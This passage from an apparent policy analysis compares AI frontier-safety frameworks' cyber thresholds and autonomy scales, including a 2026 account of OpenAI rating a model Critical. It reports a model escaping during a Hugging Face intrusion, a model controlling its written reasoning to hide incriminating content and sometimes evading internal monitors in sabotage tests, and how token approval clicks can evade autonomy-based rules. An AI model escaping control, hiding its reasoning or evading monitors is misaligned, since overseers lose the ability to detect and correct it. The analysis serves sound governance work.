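The margin prevents about four-fifths of the misses but causes roughly two unnecessary interventions for each miss it prevents. Those interventions can take a lot of computing power. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's new monitoring system uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. The caution was justified for Astra, because further tests led OpenAI to rate the model Critical 25 days after the company first said it could not rule out that rating.

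A threshold that is too high can do more harm than one that is too low. Before the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring of models' reasoning on the work it considered riskiest. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that monitoring was not running on the model that escaped. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said this was because the company had underestimated the model.

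### An approval that changes nothing

If a rule depends on how people use a system, they can sometimes avoid it by changing the use in name only. Suppose a law covers hacking systems that operate at CL5, where nobody approves anything. A gang adds a "Proceed?" prompt before each high-impact action, which a member clicks without reading. The operational level falls to CL4, and the law no longer applies. If an intrusion takes 20 hours and the prompt appears eight times, at five seconds a click, the approvals take 40 seconds. One person clicking without a break could approve 1,800 such intrusions at once, if no two prompts coincided.

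Criminals have little reason to do this, because they can ignore the law. A company that sells hacking tools has more to gain. It could ship its product with the box switched on, declare that the product operates at CL4, and leave buyers to find the setting that turns the box off.

Mayoral-Vilches's scale and the one used by Shahriar and colleagues have the same weakness, since requiring a human click can keep a system's level low on both. The autonomous share is harder to manipulate if evaluators measure it by time, because 40 seconds of clicking is less than 0.1% of 20 hours. If they measure it by decisions, however, eight empty clicks count as eight human decisions.

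Regulators could assess how well human approval works instead of whether it exists. The intervention probability in SecODD, the framework for defensive agents, is a useful first measure, but an approver who clicks without reading might score well on it because they are present and could refuse in time. An auditor would learn more by secretly adding 20 forbidden actions to the queue and counting how many the approver stopped. This test would work for a security firm that agreed to an audit, but not for a criminal gang.

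Even a genuine approval protects against only some dangers. OpenAI explained in September that the user may have to review an action before Astra continues if OpenAI's monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT or the coding agent Codex because the model may be exceeding its authority. An honest user can then stop a model that has gone too far, but a user who is the attacker will approve the action, so OpenAI needs other safeguards against misuse.

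### Rating what a system could do

To prevent this kind of evasion, a rule could use the capability level, the most autonomy a system can exercise, and ignore the operational level. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* similarly calls for testing dangerous skills with the model's strongest settings, the best available scaffolds and a version that almost never refuses, to approximate what a determined attacker could get out of the model. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists the intention to test models' full capabilities as an element that developers' policies share.

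The case for this approach is strongest for open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. They can remove the approval step, train the model to stop refusing and connect it to any scaffold. The developer cannot see this or take the model back, so the operational level at release is almost no guide to later use. OpenAI's framework therefore suggests that testers retrain a model themselves before the company releases its weights.

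Capability tests can still underestimate a model. OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound, because scaffolds and methods keep improving. In AISI's simulated networks, a tenfold increase in the token budget improved performance by up to 59%. With the full 59% gain, a model that scored 32 on the smaller budget would score about 51 on the larger one, crossing a threshold of 50 without any change to the model. A company that runs a model on its own servers can retest it and add safeguards, but nobody can do this for every downloaded copy. A rule for open-weight models therefore needs a lower threshold, to leave room for the improvements that users are likely to make.

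The capability level also barely distinguishes recent models on an autonomy scale, because almost any of them can run in a scaffold that never asks for approval. COAST could therefore put GPT-4o, which barely began AISI's 32-step attack, at CL5 alongside GPT-6.2 Astra, which solved Zero Energy in every completed run. A rule based only on that level would cover both models or neither. To separate them, the rule would have to specify what a system can achieve alone and against which targets, which brings back the dispute over skills and operations.

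The two levels would be better used to assign duties to different parties. A developer controls who gets a model and how well it protects the weights from theft, so its duties can depend on what the model could do. A security firm that uses the model controls the approvals, so its duties can depend on how much autonomy it allows, as the tiers in SecODD do. The token approval could then lower only the firm's duties, and auditors could check the approval.

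### OpenAI's change from four levels to two

Fewer levels can also be a deliberate choice. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, an entry in AGORA's database of AI rules, summarises OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, which rated models low, medium, high or critical. With safeguards in place, a model had to rate medium or below for OpenAI to deploy it, and high or below for OpenAI to continue developing it.

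In April 2025 OpenAI dropped the low and medium levels because they had no operational role in its work. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes the remaining levels, High and Critical, as two clear thresholds that correspond to specific commitments.

Only two of the three boundaries between the four levels had affected whether OpenAI could deploy or develop a model. Removing the boundary between low and medium therefore reduced protection only slightly. But it also removed a public warning, because a move from low to medium had shown outsiders that a model was getting closer to the levels that restricted deployment or development.

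OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to satisfy California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for AI developers, has three cyber tiers. They add almost nothing to the grading, because the two boundaries between them are in practically the same places as before. Tier 3 repeats the definition of Critical, and Tier 2 closely follows High. Tier 1 covers everything below Tier 2, from answering questions about published flaws to giving material help with active attacks that use known methods.

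OpenAI's two documents attach these boundaries to very different amounts of harm.

| | Deaths or serious injuries | Economic damage |
|---|---|---|
| *Preparedness Framework* | Thousands | Hundreds of billions of dollars |
| *Frontier Governance Framework* | More than 50 deaths | More than $1 billion |

If OpenAI had worked backwards from the harm to the ability that could cause it, the lower figures should have produced a lower threshold. The nearly identical wording suggests that it chose the abilities first. That may be sensible when nobody can estimate the harm reliably, but it makes it hard to argue that either threshold is in exactly the right place.

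People also make the final decision at OpenAI. The company sets pass marks for its automated tests in advance, and a result above the mark indicates that a model may have reached a threshold. An internal Safety Advisory Group then weighs all the evidence and can ask for deeper tests. It makes a recommendation, the company's leaders decide, and a committee of the board oversees them.

OpenAI has also reserved the right to require weaker safeguards if a competitor releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. It would first have to confirm rigorously that this had happened, judge that weakening its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change publicly. Its safeguards would also have to remain more protective than the competitor's. A competitor's release could therefore lead OpenAI to weaken the safeguards it requires for a model while the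 model's level stayed the same.

### What happened when a model reached the top level

The 2025 framework required OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but that work was unfinished when Astra arrived.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 7 August | Concluded that it could not rule out Critical, and required monitoring whenever Astra used tools |
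| 18 August | Disclosed a two-week pause in some training, and announced that it would revise the framework |
| 28 August | Restarted a large training run that it had put on hold |
| 1 September | Rated Astra Critical |
| 3 September | Released it as GPT-6 Astra |

In practice the halt was partial. OpenAI paused only the less secure work, moved safety research to the new systems first, and continued training on a smaller scale. By September it considered its safeguards sufficient for release. In a test of attempts to get around cyber restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These precautions are substantial, but outsiders could not check them against a written standard, because the 2025 framework had none for the Critical level and OpenAI decided what that level required when it already had a Critical-level model awaiting release.

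OpenAI cited the Hugging Face intrusion and the early evidence about Astra as its reasons for revising the framework. It wanted stronger evidence that models behave as intended throughout training, and planned to combine monitoring, alignment and security in one approach. Constantin called this a rewrite, though OpenAI promised only to "evolve" the document. OpenAI did not mention a finer scale of cyber ability in the announcement.

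Some of the new duties come in steps, but the steps don't follow the framework's levels. OpenAI required the new monitoring for training and evaluations that involve tools if the model was at least as capable as Sol. For Astra, it extended the requirement to all use with tools. Sol is rated High, so the step it marks falls within the High level, and earlier High models, such as 5.3-Codex, presumably fall below that step.

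Proposals since then have moved towards duties for each stage of a model's life. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. Ideally these would be safety cases, evidence-based arguments about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify the practice. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* separated safeguards for research, internal use and release to customers.

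A safety case would make it less important whether a model scored just above or below a cutoff, because the developer would have to argue that the model is safe either way. But someone would still have to decide which runs count as "frontier" and whether the argument is good enough to proceed. Both are yes-or-no decisions, and the second may be harder for an outsider to check than a test score.

The protection a duty provides can also change after a company assigns it to a level. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra controls its written reasoning better than Sol did and is less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers asked it to carry out certain kinds of sabotage, it could sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors. OpenAI also found that Astra was less likely than Sol to break safety restrictions in general, so these results do not show that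 it was more dangerous overall. But monitoring may protect less against a stronger model, and a rule that relies on monitoring at one level may need another safeguard at the next.

### Who grades autonomy?

None of the main developers' cyber thresholds is a graded scale of autonomy. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, acting without human involvement is a condition in the definition of Critical. When OpenAI assesses whether a model might cause severe harm against everyone's wishes, it can also argue that the model is safe because it cannot carry out the necessary tasks by itself.

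OpenAI grades autonomy, but when assessing the risk that people will lose control of a model. At the lowest of three tiers in the *Frontier Governance Framework*, a model reliably completes complex tasks with many steps but falls short of human experts. At the middle tier, it roughly equals an expert on long tasks and can reliably evade detection. At the top tier, it surpasses the best experts on most complex projects, works alone for extended periods and can evade detection even when people monitor its reasoning. OpenAI describes most of this scale as exploratory. The scale also combines autonomy with expertise and deception, so a model that worked alone for a month without hiding anything would not clearly fit any tier.

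Google DeepMind once had a cyber threshold based on autonomy. Its first *Frontier Safety Framework*, from May 2024, had one level for a model that could fully automate opportunistic attacks on poorly defended organisations, and another for a model that could enable an amateur to carry out severe attacks. The September 2025 version has a single cyber level, which depends on how much a model helps with high-impact attacks. A model that reaches it needs a satisfactory safety case before general release. The company's tests also have a lower "alert threshold", which prompts closer examination before a model reaches that level. This works like OpenAI's safety margin, except that DeepMind specifies the lower threshold in advance.

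The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* had no formal cyber threshold. It set thresholds for weapons of mass destruction and for automated AI research, and listed cyber operations as an area to investigate, possibly with different access for different users.

The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from July 2025, includes cyber offence among the risks that developers of the most advanced models must assess if they sign it. It calls for them to define measurable risk tiers based on what models can do, including at least one that the model has not reached. It does not prescribe the tiers, so a developer could use an autonomy scale to comply, but so far OpenAI has complied using its existing definitions.

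| Framework | Cyber levels | Main duty | Role of autonomy in the cyber levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Two | Safeguards before release at High, and during development at Critical | A condition for the top level |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | One | A satisfactory safety case before general release | None of its own |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | No formal level | Further investigation | None |
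| EU Code, July 2025 | Each developer sets its own | Keep the risk acceptable, or hold the model back | Left to the developer |

Anthropic restricted a model even though there was no formal threshold. In April 2026 it decided against general release of Claude Mythos Preview because the model could find and exploit zero-days autonomously, Csernatoni and Pawlak report. It first gave access to organisations that maintain critical software, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and in June it added 150 more in fifteen countries. OpenAI similarly released Astra's most advanced cyber functions first to a small group of testers and then to a programme for defenders.

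Staged access is a kind of graded response, but the companies grade users rather than the model's autonomy. Giving defenders access first lets them fix flaws before attackers can find them with the same tool. Each organisation still either gets access or does not, and the companies have to decide which ones to trust.

Governments can override those decisions. Csernatoni and Pawlak wrote in July 2026 that an American export-control directive required Anthropic to suspend access to two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees. This effectively disabled both models for every customer. The directive restricted access by nationality, which no scale of autonomy measures.
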